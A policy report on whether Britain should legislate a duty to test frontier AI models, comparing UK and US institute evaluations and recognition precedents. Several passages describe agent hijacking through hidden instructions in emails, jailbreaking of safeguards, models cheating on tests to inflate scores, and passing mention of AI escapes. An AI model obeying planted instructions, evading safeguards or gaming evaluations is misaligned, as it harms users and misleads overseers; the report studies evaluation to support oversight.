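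### Would a testing law have helped in September?

Supporters of a testing duty can reasonably cite the hold as evidence that access based on developers' consent is easily lost. AISI lost early access to an important model without any known quarrel with Anthropic. Sceptics reply that no British Act could have changed the White House's decision. Whether a duty would have helped depends on how far Washington would have gone if a developer had refused to comply with the hold.

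If the White House had been unwilling to go beyond a request, a British statute would have made a difference. Anthropic would have had a legal duty to Britain and no conflicting duty under American law. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with both governments could have told the White House that it had no choice. American officials would then have had to back down or issue a formal order. A court could have reviewed that order, and its legal basis would have been doubtful for remote testing.

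But the administration issued such an order in June despite the legal doubts. Developers also need more from Washington than permission to share a model. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that officials were choosing which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI early. A developer might rather pay a British fine than annoy the officials who decide when it can launch its next product.

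Enforcement would also have been too slow. Ofcom took six months to go from its first demand to its first fine against 4chan, whereas Narayan's lobbying restored AISI's access 17 days after the hold became public.

A market-access condition would have worked faster, because it takes effect without a fine. It would not have affected Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. It could have delayed British sales of the models launched on 22 September until AISI had tested them. That would have put commercial pressure on the companies to settle the matter with Washington, but British customers would have gone without the models because of a dispute between two governments.

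The hold is therefore weaker evidence for a statute than advocates suggest, though it doesn't show that a statute would be useless. A duty would help most when a developer was reluctant or under informal pressure. An agreement with Washington would be most useful where American law blocked access. Britain could sign the agreement first, but without a duty, a developer with American permission to let AISI test its model could still refuse.

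## How far do American and British evaluations cover the same ground?

Britain would have less need of its own access to American models if American agencies already ran the same tests and shared the results. The testing overlaps a lot, since AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models from mostly the same companies and for some of the same dangers. But CAISI has no more power than AISI to demand access to a model, and it has largely stopped publishing its results. When the two institutes tested the same models in 2024, they also reached different conclusions about which was better at hacking.

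### CAISI in late 2026

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it, and no Act of Congress sets out its powers. It works under NIST's general authority to do research and develop voluntary standards, which doesn't let it compel developers to do anything. Its official name changed again this autumn, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI.

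In 2025 Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CAISI to concentrate on what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems as well as American ones. He also told it to guard against unnecessary regulation of American technology by foreign governments. British ministers who wanted CAISI's help with a testing duty would be asking an agency told to resist foreign rules it considers burdensome.

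CAISI is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10m would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director.

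Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money. Both could happen, but the first matters more to a British regulator because it would have no way to tell what an edited result had left out.

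Like AISI, CAISI gets access through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that they continue under updated memoranda. The agreements cover testing before and after release.

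By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of advanced models that developers had not yet released. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, but one model can go through several evaluations, so the figures don't show which has tested more models. NIST says that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Some of the tests take place in classified settings. Experts from across the government can join the tests, so CAISI can draw on more people than its own budget pays for.

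### The June order and the NSA

Less than a month after NIST's announcement, Trump gave other agencies the leading role in cyber testing. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told three agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian systems. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, when designing the process, but the order doesn't list Commerce among the bodies the NSA consults before designating a model.

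The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". If AISI counts as one of those partners, it would get access after the American agencies, which would be consistent with the September 2026 hold.

Outsiders cannot check how far the American and British evaluations overlap, because the White House has kept its testing framework secret since finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing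 Framework*.

None of this testing is formally compulsory. The order says that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is the June export order against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had since cleared GPT-5.6 for general release.

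The think tank is right that the threat of another export order makes developers' consent less free than it looks, though "licensing system" is a little strong for a process that has no published criteria and that developers have no legal duty to apply to. AISI can't make a comparable threat, so developers may now give American testers access that they would refuse to British ones.

### Auditors, state laws and bills in Congress

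The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies mainly on private checks. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

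The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. It also contains a promise that models won't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

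None of the four layers is a government test. The auditor mainly judges whether a company's controls work, not how much damage the model could do without them. An auditor might confirm that a company runs its biological weapons test before every release without noticing that the test is too easy. The accord also covers a different set of companies from CAISI's agreements. Meta and Nvidia signed it but aren't among the developers that NIST and Axios list, while Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the accord.

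American state laws impose some duties on developers, mostly to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue of more than $500m to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires a government test or a private audit.

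Illinois goes further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Yearly audits are too infrequent for models that developers replace every few months, though they could show whether a company follows its own testing rules. The disclosure laws may be more useful to Britain in the short term, since AISI can read the published frameworks without permission.

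Congress is considering bills that would require much more. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared the three main proposals on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This requirement is the closest American equivalent to a British market-access condition. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is lighter and would set no binding federal safety standards.

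All three proposals would involve government testing, and the MONITOR Act would make a launch depend on the result. If any of them passed, Britain could expect fuller and more regular American evaluations. But none is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so British ministers can't plan on American testing powers before 2028.

### The two institutes side by side

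The table compares the institutes as they stood in early December 2026.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with known agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft |
| Timing | Before and after release | Before and after release, but may have to wait for American agencies |
| Depth of access | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards; classified testing possible | Varies; has included versions without safeguards and details of how safeguards work |
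| Main risks | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, foreign AI systems | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical misuse, loss of control, effects on society |
| Publication | Mostly methods since June 2026 | Regular reports on trends and some individual models |
| After a bad result | Feedback to the developer; the Commerce Department can restrict exports | Advice to the developer and warnings to the British government |

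American and British evaluations duplicate each other most clearly in cyber and biological testing of models from the four developers listed in both columns. A developer preparing a launch has to support both teams, explain the same model to them and fix whatever they find. This takes up engineers' time in the developer's busiest weeks.

Some of that repetition is useful. If each institute found 60% of a model's serious flaws, and their chances of finding a given flaw were independent, together they would find 84%, because both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). In practice, the institutes probably miss some of the same flaws, partly because they use similar methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. Common software makes results easier to compare,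 but its errors may affect everyone who uses it.

American agencies can run some tests that AISI would struggle to match. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing among the advantages that the American government has and private companies don't. Britain has its own versions of most of these, including a biological and chemical defence laboratory at Porton Down, but it can't use American secrets without American consent.

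CAISI also compares American and Chinese models as part of its work on international competition. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and several American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). CAISI tested the models' skills and security, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. AISI tests Chinese models too, but it has no comparable duty to show how far ahead American companies are.

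AISI does more work than CAISI on loss of control, which Lutnick's 2025 instructions to CAISI didn't mention. American agencies may have started testing for it since the escapes and break-ins of the summer, but they have published little evidence of it. AISI also studies effects on society, such as people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which fall largely outside CAISI's national security work.

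The two countries' publication practices have diverged further this year. In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News.

CAISI still makes some of its work public. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale, which supplies data and tests for AI, had published a benchmark for chemical risk through its partnership with the centre. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model improves what a person can do. A typical uplift study compares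 the work of a group that has the model with that of a group that doesn't. British testers can use the method, but they won't learn from it what CAISI found when it tested a particular model.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum agreeing to develop tests, share information, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. By the end of the year their institutes had gone further and published two joint reports on tests they had begun before the models were released. These reports are still the most detailed public evidence of how the institutes' results compare.

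The first report, in November 2024, covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared it with the earlier version and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The second, in December, covered OpenAI's o1 and compared it with those four models. Each institute chose and ran its own tasks, and they reported the results together, so each evaluation was closer to two tests of one model than to a single shared test.

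| Task | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet (November) | Best comparison model | o1 (December) | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" level cyber challenges | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning program | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |

The first two rows give success rates. The American institute used public challenges in which an agent must break into a system or crack a code to find a hidden piece of text. The British institute used 47 challenges at four levels of difficulty and had developed 32 of them privately. The third row gives a score for making another AI program faster or more accurate, where 0% means no improvement and 100% matches the best human result.

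The American and British halves of the report differ on which of the five models was the most capable hacker. In the American tests, o1 beat every other model by at least ten percentage points. It solved every challenge that any of them had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them could. In the British tests, o1 was ten points behind the best comparison model.

The November results also differed, but only slightly. In the American tests, the upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model (35%). In the British tests, Sonnet scored higher than that model. If the 40 American challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the margin of error on Sonnet's score would be about 15 percentage points either way.

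An institute's own scores could also change within a month. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the American machine learning tasks in November. In December it was one of the comparison models, yet the best score among them was 49%. On the British cyber tasks, the best comparison model scored 46% in December, although none of those models had scored above 36% in November. The testers had presumably changed the tasks, the tools or the number of attempts, so a reader can't safely compare November scores with December ones.

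AISI's private challenges reduce the risk that a model will reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published challenges and their solutions. But because AISI's challenges are unpublished, outsiders can't repeat the test or judge how hard it was.

AISI also ran its own software engineering and reasoning tasks on the upgraded Sonnet. The model succeeded on 66% of the engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the best comparison model, and on 47% of the reasoning tasks, compared with 35%. In biology, the American testers found that giving the model specialist software noticeably improved its work with DNA and protein sequences. Testing it without the software would have underestimated what it could help a scientist do.

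Both institutes also tried to get past the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. The American team used publicly known techniques, and AISI added some of its own. Both broadly concluded that a determined user could often get round the safeguards in the version they tested. Their agreement is reassuring, but it was easy to reach because researchers had found the same weakness in other models.

### Dividing the work since 2025

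By 2025 the institutes were spending less effort on scoring the same models and more on finding flaws that developers could fix. In September OpenAI described the institutes' work on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI focused on whether an outsider could take control of the agent. It found two previously unknown security weaknesses. Combining them with another attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

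AISI worked on the safeguards against biological misuse in both products. OpenAI gave it non-public information about their design, along with versions with some protections removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Neither institute's work could have replaced the other's, because the American institute was protecting users from attackers while AISI was stopping users from misusing the model.

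Anthropic's account from the same month describes more direct overlap. Both institutes repeatedly tested the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with dangerous requests, including early versions of the filters. They found several kinds of weakness, one of which led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of patching individual faults. The company said regular access over several months was more useful than a single test before launch. That supports the fear that a statutory test in a fixed window could replace more useful, regular access.

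These accounts come from the developers, who chose which findings to publish and had reason to present the cooperation favourably. They are still good evidence that outside testers found real problems, but weaker evidence of how many remained.

The institutes also supported a public competition to hijack AI agents, whose results appeared in 2026. More than 400 participants tried over 250,000 times to get 13 frontier models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. Participants hijacked every model at least once. A small institute could not make that many attempts itself, so it makes sense for institutes to share the work of competitions like this.

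AISI and CAISI have since tested Kimi K3 together. A Chinese model is easier to test jointly than a new American one, because the two governments have similar security concerns about it and no American company's secrets are at risk. This test is therefore weak evidence that Washington would agree to joint tests of every American model before release.

### How two testers get different scores

The wider network of national AI institutes has tried to find out why testers disagree. This work began in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts when it should have relied on a supplied text, and its performance in several languages. Even with the same model, testers have to agree on how to word each question, which computers to run the model on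 and how to extract its final answer.

The second exercise, in February 2025, concentrated on language and grading. Institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about topics such as crime and privacy. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The testers used another AI model to grade the answers, then had people check its judgments, and the people sometimes disagreed with the model. A common difficulty was grading answers that opened with a refusal but went on to give some of the help requested. Two institutes could record different results from identical transcripts of such a conversation.

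A third exercise in July 2025 covered agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the work on cyber attacks. AISI's part examined the effect of test settings such as the number of attempts. The organisers were more interested in how to run the tests than in the scores. Participants came from eight countries and the European Commission, but not from the United States. AISI may therefore now share more of its testing methods with Japan and Australia than with CAISI, though most of the models are American.

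#### Prompts and attempts

The largest measured effect of a change in prompts comes from an American study that the two institutes worked on together. In January 2025 they tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The strongest of the new attacks that the testers developed for this model worked 81% of the time. A report based on the old attacks would have made the model look far safer than it was.

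Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across a set of hijacking tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 20% of the time therefore has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. One institute could accurately report 20% and another 89% for the same ability. The higher figure is usually more relevant to security, because a hacker who fails can try again.

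#### Tools and computing power

An agent also does better when testers let it work for longer. In a 2026 study, AISI had models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Raising the limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and AISI found no sign that the gains were levelling off. An institute with a small computing budget could therefore underestimate a model even if its testers were just as skilled. This is a particular concern with CAISI, which has $10m a year.

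A model can inflate its score by cheating on a test. If one institute reads the records and removes successes the model got by cheating while the other counts them, their results will differ even though the model did the same things.

### When one result can replace the other

British testers can readily use American evidence that a model can do something dangerous. If CAISI has a record of a model taking over a realistic company network without human help, AISI doesn't need to spend three weeks testing whether the model can do this. British testers would want to read the record to rule out cheating, but they could then start from the American result and might study how the attack would work against a hospital or a water company.

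A test that finds no danger is much harder to rely on than one that does, because the testers may have used weak prompts, too few attempts or too little computing power. To accept such a result, AISI would need to know which version of the model CAISI tested, whether the safeguards were on, what tools the model had, how many attempts the testers made and how they graded them. It would also need to see enough of the records to check the grading.

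Even a very thorough American test would leave some British questions unanswered. CAISI might not have tested for loss of control, or might have tested the model without a filter that the developer uses in Britain, and AISI would then have to run those tests itself. For nuclear weapons information, however, AISI would often have to accept an American conclusion because it couldn't see the evidence.

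For ordinary cyber and biological tests, the institutes could avoid some repetition by dividing the tasks in advance and exchanging full records. They would also need to run a few of the same tasks in the same way to check each other's work. The 2024 tests mostly lacked these shared tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement over o1 came from the tasks and how much from the way the testers ran them.

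American results in their present form can't replace AISI's tests. CAISI has largely stopped publishing its evaluations of leading models, and the NSA's benchmark is classified. The two governments may share more in private, though the September hold suggests that Britain can't count on it. If CAISI told AISI only that it had found no serious risk, AISI couldn't tell how long CAISI had spent testing the model.

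## Could Britain accept American test results in place of its own?

British regulators already rely on American checks in other fields. They accept American inspectors' reports on US drug factories, and the aviation authority accepts some American design approvals without issuing its own. A similar arrangement for AI could spare developers a second set of tests. But such arrangements depend on agreed standards and on reports that the other country can read, and AI testing has few of either.

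### Four ways to use another country's tests

In joint testing, two countries' institutes test the same model under a common plan or with shared results. When they only share results, each runs its own tests and sends its findings to the other, which decides what to do with them. Under unilateral recognition, one country accepts another's tests or approvals without requiring the same in return. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's tests or approvals as meeting its own requirements. Recognition changes a company's legal duties, whereas joint testing and sharing results only save work.

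#### Joint work on aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) come close to joint testing when they approve a new aircraft. The FAA and CAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2021), which rest on a 1995 agreement between the two governments, let an American manufacturer apply for British approval while the FAA is still assessing the design. The CAA then writes a risk-based work plan that names the features it will concentrate on, shares the plan with the manufacturer and the FAA, and relies on American findings as far as it can. According to the FAA, Britain accepts some American design approvals automatically and carries out a technical validation of others.

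A finding that the FAA makes under British rules has the same force as a British one. If the FAA and its British counterpart interpret a rule differently, the authority whose rule it is decides. Each also audits a sample of the other's approvals to check that its trust is still justified. According to the FAA's *Simulator Implementation Procedures* (2022), the two authorities had to reach "mutual satisfaction" with each other's systems before either accepted the other's evaluations of flight simulators.

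#### Sharing reports on drug factories

The main American–British treaty on product testing dates from February 2019 and took effect on 1 January 2021, according to NIST's *US-UK Mutual Recognition Agreement*. The British government's summary, *UK-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement*, lists telecoms equipment, electromagnetic interference and drug factory inspections as the treaty's subjects.

The section on drug factories in the US and UK governments' *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* is largely a system for sharing results, despite the treaty's name. An inspectorate must send a routine inspection report within 30 days of a request. Accepting the report means relying on its factual findings. The importing country can refuse a report if it contains serious inconsistencies or if there is other evidence of danger, but it must give reasons. It can also ask for a new inspection and carry one out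 itself if the other side declines. Under the treaty, these visits should be exceptional, and local inspectors may join them.

#### Mutual recognition of equipment certificates

Under the same treaty, Britain and the United States recognise each other's certificates for radios and other electronic equipment. An American certification body on the treaty's list can certify a router for the British market, but it applies British rules. The treaty expressly does not treat the two countries' standards as equivalent. Under a similar agreement for AI, an American body would run a British test.

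A separate treaty, the *UK-USA Mutual Recognition Agreement on marine equipment* (2025), goes further. Under it, Britain accepts designated equipment that American bodies have certified to American requirements, without further testing. This is possible because both countries base their rules for such equipment on international maritime conventions, which have no equivalent for AI.

#### Unilateral recognition of medicines and of federal rules

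Britain's drug regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), uses unilateral recognition. Since January 2024 it has offered a shorter review to companies that already have approval from one of seven foreign authorities, including the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its *International Recognition Procedure* sets timetables of 60 and 110 days, compared with 150 to 210 days for an ordinary national application. The agency still reviews each application and can reject it.

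The company must supply the foreign regulator's complete assessment reports, with only personal information blacked out, before the MHRA will start its review. The MHRA will not rely on emergency approvals or on approvals that were themselves based on another regulator's work. If another of the listed authorities has rejected the product, the company must say so and explain why.

These rules would be demanding for AI, because a medicine containing a first-in-class active substance goes on the 110-day timetable and every new frontier model is, in a sense, the first of its kind. American approvals may also save less time than European ones. Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports that Tasneem Fatima Keshavji, who runs the scheme, said companies relying on the EU's medicines agency could expect approval within 60 days but others might wait longer. British drug law developed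 from EU law, so a British reviewer probably has fewer differences to resolve in a European file than in an American one.

California applies unilateral recognition to another government's rules rather than its test results. Under the state's AI safety law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on reporting critical incidents if its standard is substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can declare that it will follow the federal standard, and following it then counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules. If the developer breaks that standard, it also breaks California law. The office must cancel the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The clause applies only to incident reporting.

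### What recognition would need from AI testing

These precedents differ in their details, but they share conditions that a British recognition clause would also have to meet.

One is a common standard. Whoever certifies a router knows which British rule the router has to meet, and California's officials can compare a federal reporting deadline with their own. But neither Britain nor the United States has a legal limit on how capable a model may be at hacking before it is too dangerous to sell. AISI and CAISI were due to work on standards for AI models under the technology deal that Washington suspended in December 2025.

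A common standard would be easier to write if the British duty required only that a model be tested, not that it pass. The two countries would then need to agree on what counts as a serious test, but not on how much danger to tolerate. Britain could accept an American test without accepting the US government's judgment that the model was safe enough to launch.

That would still require a reasonably precise definition of the test. The two institutes' different rankings in 2024 show how much results depend on the choice of tasks and settings. The definition could set a minimum computing budget and number of attempts, and require testing a version of the model without safeguards. It should leave the tasks open, because a fixed list would soon become too easy or leak into training data. Similarly, when the ordinary rules don't suit an unusual aircraft design, aviation regulators write special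 conditions for it that aim at the same level of safety.

The testing body must also be competent and remain so. The drug factory rules let American inspectors depart from British procedures as long as their system is comparable and produces adequate information. CAISI would probably meet that standard for technical skill, though its small budget limits how many thorough tests it can run. Its independence is more doubtful because of its staff's informal reports to the White House. The treaty on electronic equipment offers a remedy. If Britain challenges a certification body and the joint committees can't agree, they must suspend the body at Britain's request, potentially within about 20 days.

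The recognised body could be outside the US government. Private companies certify much of the equipment that crosses borders, and Britain could recognise independent American evaluators who can run a British test in California. Britain would then not have to rely on CAISI being willing to share its work. But the developer would usually choose and pay the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. AISI would therefore need to audit the evaluators' work regularly.

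AI testing differs most from the precedents in access to the underlying results. An American drug inspector has 30 days to send a report to London. No published agreement sets such a deadline for CAISI, or obliges it to send AISI anything about a particular model. The complete record of a successful biological test may also contain the dangerous instructions that the testers were looking for, and American export law might restrict sending them abroad. British staff with security clearance could read such records at a secure site in the United States, if Washington allowed it.

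Finally, under every precedent, the importing side can reconsider a product it has accepted. Under the equipment treaty, a regulator that finds a product dangerous can ban or recall it at once and explain the decision to the other government within 15 days. Parliament could easily write a similar right into a testing Act. But reconsidering an American result would mean testing the model again, and AISI can do that only if the developer gives it access. Recognition therefore works best when the regulator has its own power to require a test.

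#### Recognising a test that nobody has to take

The California clause suggests that Britain could recognise American tests even though they are voluntary, because the federal document the clause accepts can be mere guidance. A British Act could likewise let a developer choose an American test in place of part of the British one. A developer that made this choice would breach British law if it then failed to complete the test or supply the records, though the test would remain voluntary in the United States.

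Secrecy is a harder problem. The MHRA wouldn't accept an American drug approval if the company had redacted the evidence, and AISI would have little reason to accept a classified test with only a sentence of reassurance. Some American reviews may not produce anything that could be called a result. A British regulator can't tell from the July clearance of GPT-5.6, for example, which dangers officials tested for.

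### Would American tests make a British duty redundant?

The argument that Britain doesn't need a testing duty because America already tests the models assumes that American tests cover the same risks, reach the same models in time, produce results that Britain can see, and will continue. The argument can be weak even if each of these four premises sounds plausible. For example, if each were 80% likely to hold for a given model, and they were independent, all four would hold only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). This figure is only illustrative, because the premises aren't independent. A quarrel between the governments could end both the sharing and the testing arrangements.

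British and American tests largely address the same risks for cyber attacks and biological weapons, but much less so for loss of control or effects on society. British conditions also matter. The MHRA assesses changes that affect patient safety in light of British medical practice, even when a foreign regulator has already approved them. AISI would similarly want to know whether a model could attack software that British hospitals use and American ones don't.

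The case for accepting American results is stronger on which models get tested, since CAISI works with every developer known to work with AISI. But neither institute has a known agreement with Meta or the Chinese developers, so a British duty on every frontier model sold in Britain would cover companies whose models CAISI might not test until after release.

Timing is a bigger problem. If American agencies used the full 30 days that their framework allows and the developer launched the next morning, AISI would have no time to check the results before British customers got the model, even if the agencies sent them at once. The 30-day deadline for drug factory reports would be too slow, because the report could arrive a month after the launch. A useful agreement would require CAISI to send its records within a day or two, or as it completed each part of the test.

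Britain also has no guarantee of seeing the results of American tests, and even an excellent test is of no use to Britain if the US government does not share the results.

It is hard to judge whether American testing will continue, though demand for it seems strong. The White House has expanded its role in testing this year, and members of Congress want to make some of it compulsory. Even if testing continues, the United States might stop cooperating with Britain. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States after the Trump administration cut off access to Fable. The equipment treaty lets a country suspend recognition if the other no longer maintains authorities capable of carrying out the agreement. Britain would want the same right if it relied on CAISI, which has no statute of its own.

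The redundancy argument therefore shows that AISI needn't repeat every American test, but not that Britain can do without its own access. Saving money isn't a compelling reason to rely on the Americans either. The November Budget allocated another £500m to frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't specify how much of this is for testing, but Britain evidently expects to keep doing its own.

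Recognition also cannot replace a British testing duty, because it depends on having one. The MHRA can recognise an American drug approval because British law requires a company to have an approval. Without a British testing duty, an American test would have no requirement to satisfy. AISI could still read and use American results, as it can today, but that would only be information sharing.

### Would recognition make a duty easier to accept?

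Developers have complained about repeated national tests for almost as long as the institutes have existed. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that AI companies couldn't jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Only a few countries had institutes at the time and none could compel a test, so he was objecting mostly to requirements that might come later.

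In August 2025, while California was debating SB 53, OpenAI asked the state's governor to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. California would then have accepted a promise to cooperate, whatever the tests later found or left out. The clause it passed the following month was much narrower. Britain would be wise to refuse the broader version too, because an agreement with CAISI shows that a developer is willing to have its models tested, but not that CAISI has tested the model in question.

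More recent remarks suggest that some companies would accept outside checks in principle. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Liam Byrne (2026) reproduces the Prime Minister's evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. Burnham said that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed because progress was outrunning the guardrails. This is a second-hand account, and a company can want international guardrails without wanting a British regulator to test its models. Byrne, who chairs the business committee, was sceptical. He asked whether the companies would really go along with Burnham's principles, pointing out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator had published about its safety work.

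Recognising American results would mostly resolve the complaint about repeated testing. It would do little to reassure a developer that mainly fears Britain will leak its secrets or delay its launch, because AISI would still need access for the remaining tests. It might also add a worry, since the developer would have to let British officials read records that it had expected only Americans to see.

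The US government's reaction is harder to predict. Recognition would give American tests legal value abroad, which should appeal to an administration that told CAISI to resist unnecessary foreign regulation. A developer could tell Washington that cooperating with CAISI also removed a barrier to its British sales. But Britain would be asking for detailed results from an administration that has become more secretive about them. Recognition would also give Washington some control over how quickly a model could reach British customers, since withholding test results could slow the British process.

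Recognition appeals to British ministers mainly because it would make a testing duty less burdensome. Reynolds fears that developers might keep new models out of Britain, and a shorter test would give them less reason to do so. But ministers have not yet accepted a testing duty.

Other countries would probably ask for the same treatment. World Trade Organization rules on services let a member recognise another's certificates, but require it to give other members a fair chance to show that theirs deserve recognition too. Britain could meet this requirement by publishing criteria and keeping an open list of testing bodies, much as the MHRA accepts approvals from seven authorities. Japan's or Singapore's AI institute could then apply. Britain should also refuse, as the MHRA does, to accept approvals that rest on another body's work. Otherwise several countries could rely on a single weak test,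 with each regulator assuming that another had checked it.

### A recognition clause at work

Suppose an Act of Parliament bans the supply of untested frontier models and requires tests covering cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the strength of safeguards. The Act lets AISI accept a foreign test if a listed body ran it by a method that meets the British minimum. The developer must arrange for AISI to receive the full records and list any changes made to the model since the test. AISI may repeat a sample of the tasks and later reopen its decision.

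Suppose an American developer wants to sell a new model in Britain. CAISI has tested the model without safeguards for cyber and biological risk, and the developer has since adjusted the safeguards for launch. The model's underlying abilities have barely changed, so AISI can accept CAISI's findings about them after a check. It can't accept American findings about the earlier safeguards, because those have changed, and it has no American findings on loss of control.

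The table uses invented but plausible figures. It assumes that each institute has one team, which works on one subject at a time.

| Subject | CAISI's test | AISI's work without recognition | AISI's work with recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | 10 days | 10 days | 2 days |
| Biological weapons | 8 days | 8 days | 2 days |
| Loss of control | None | 7 days | 7 days |
| Final safeguards | None | 5 days | 5 days |
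| Total | 18 days | 30 days | 16 days |

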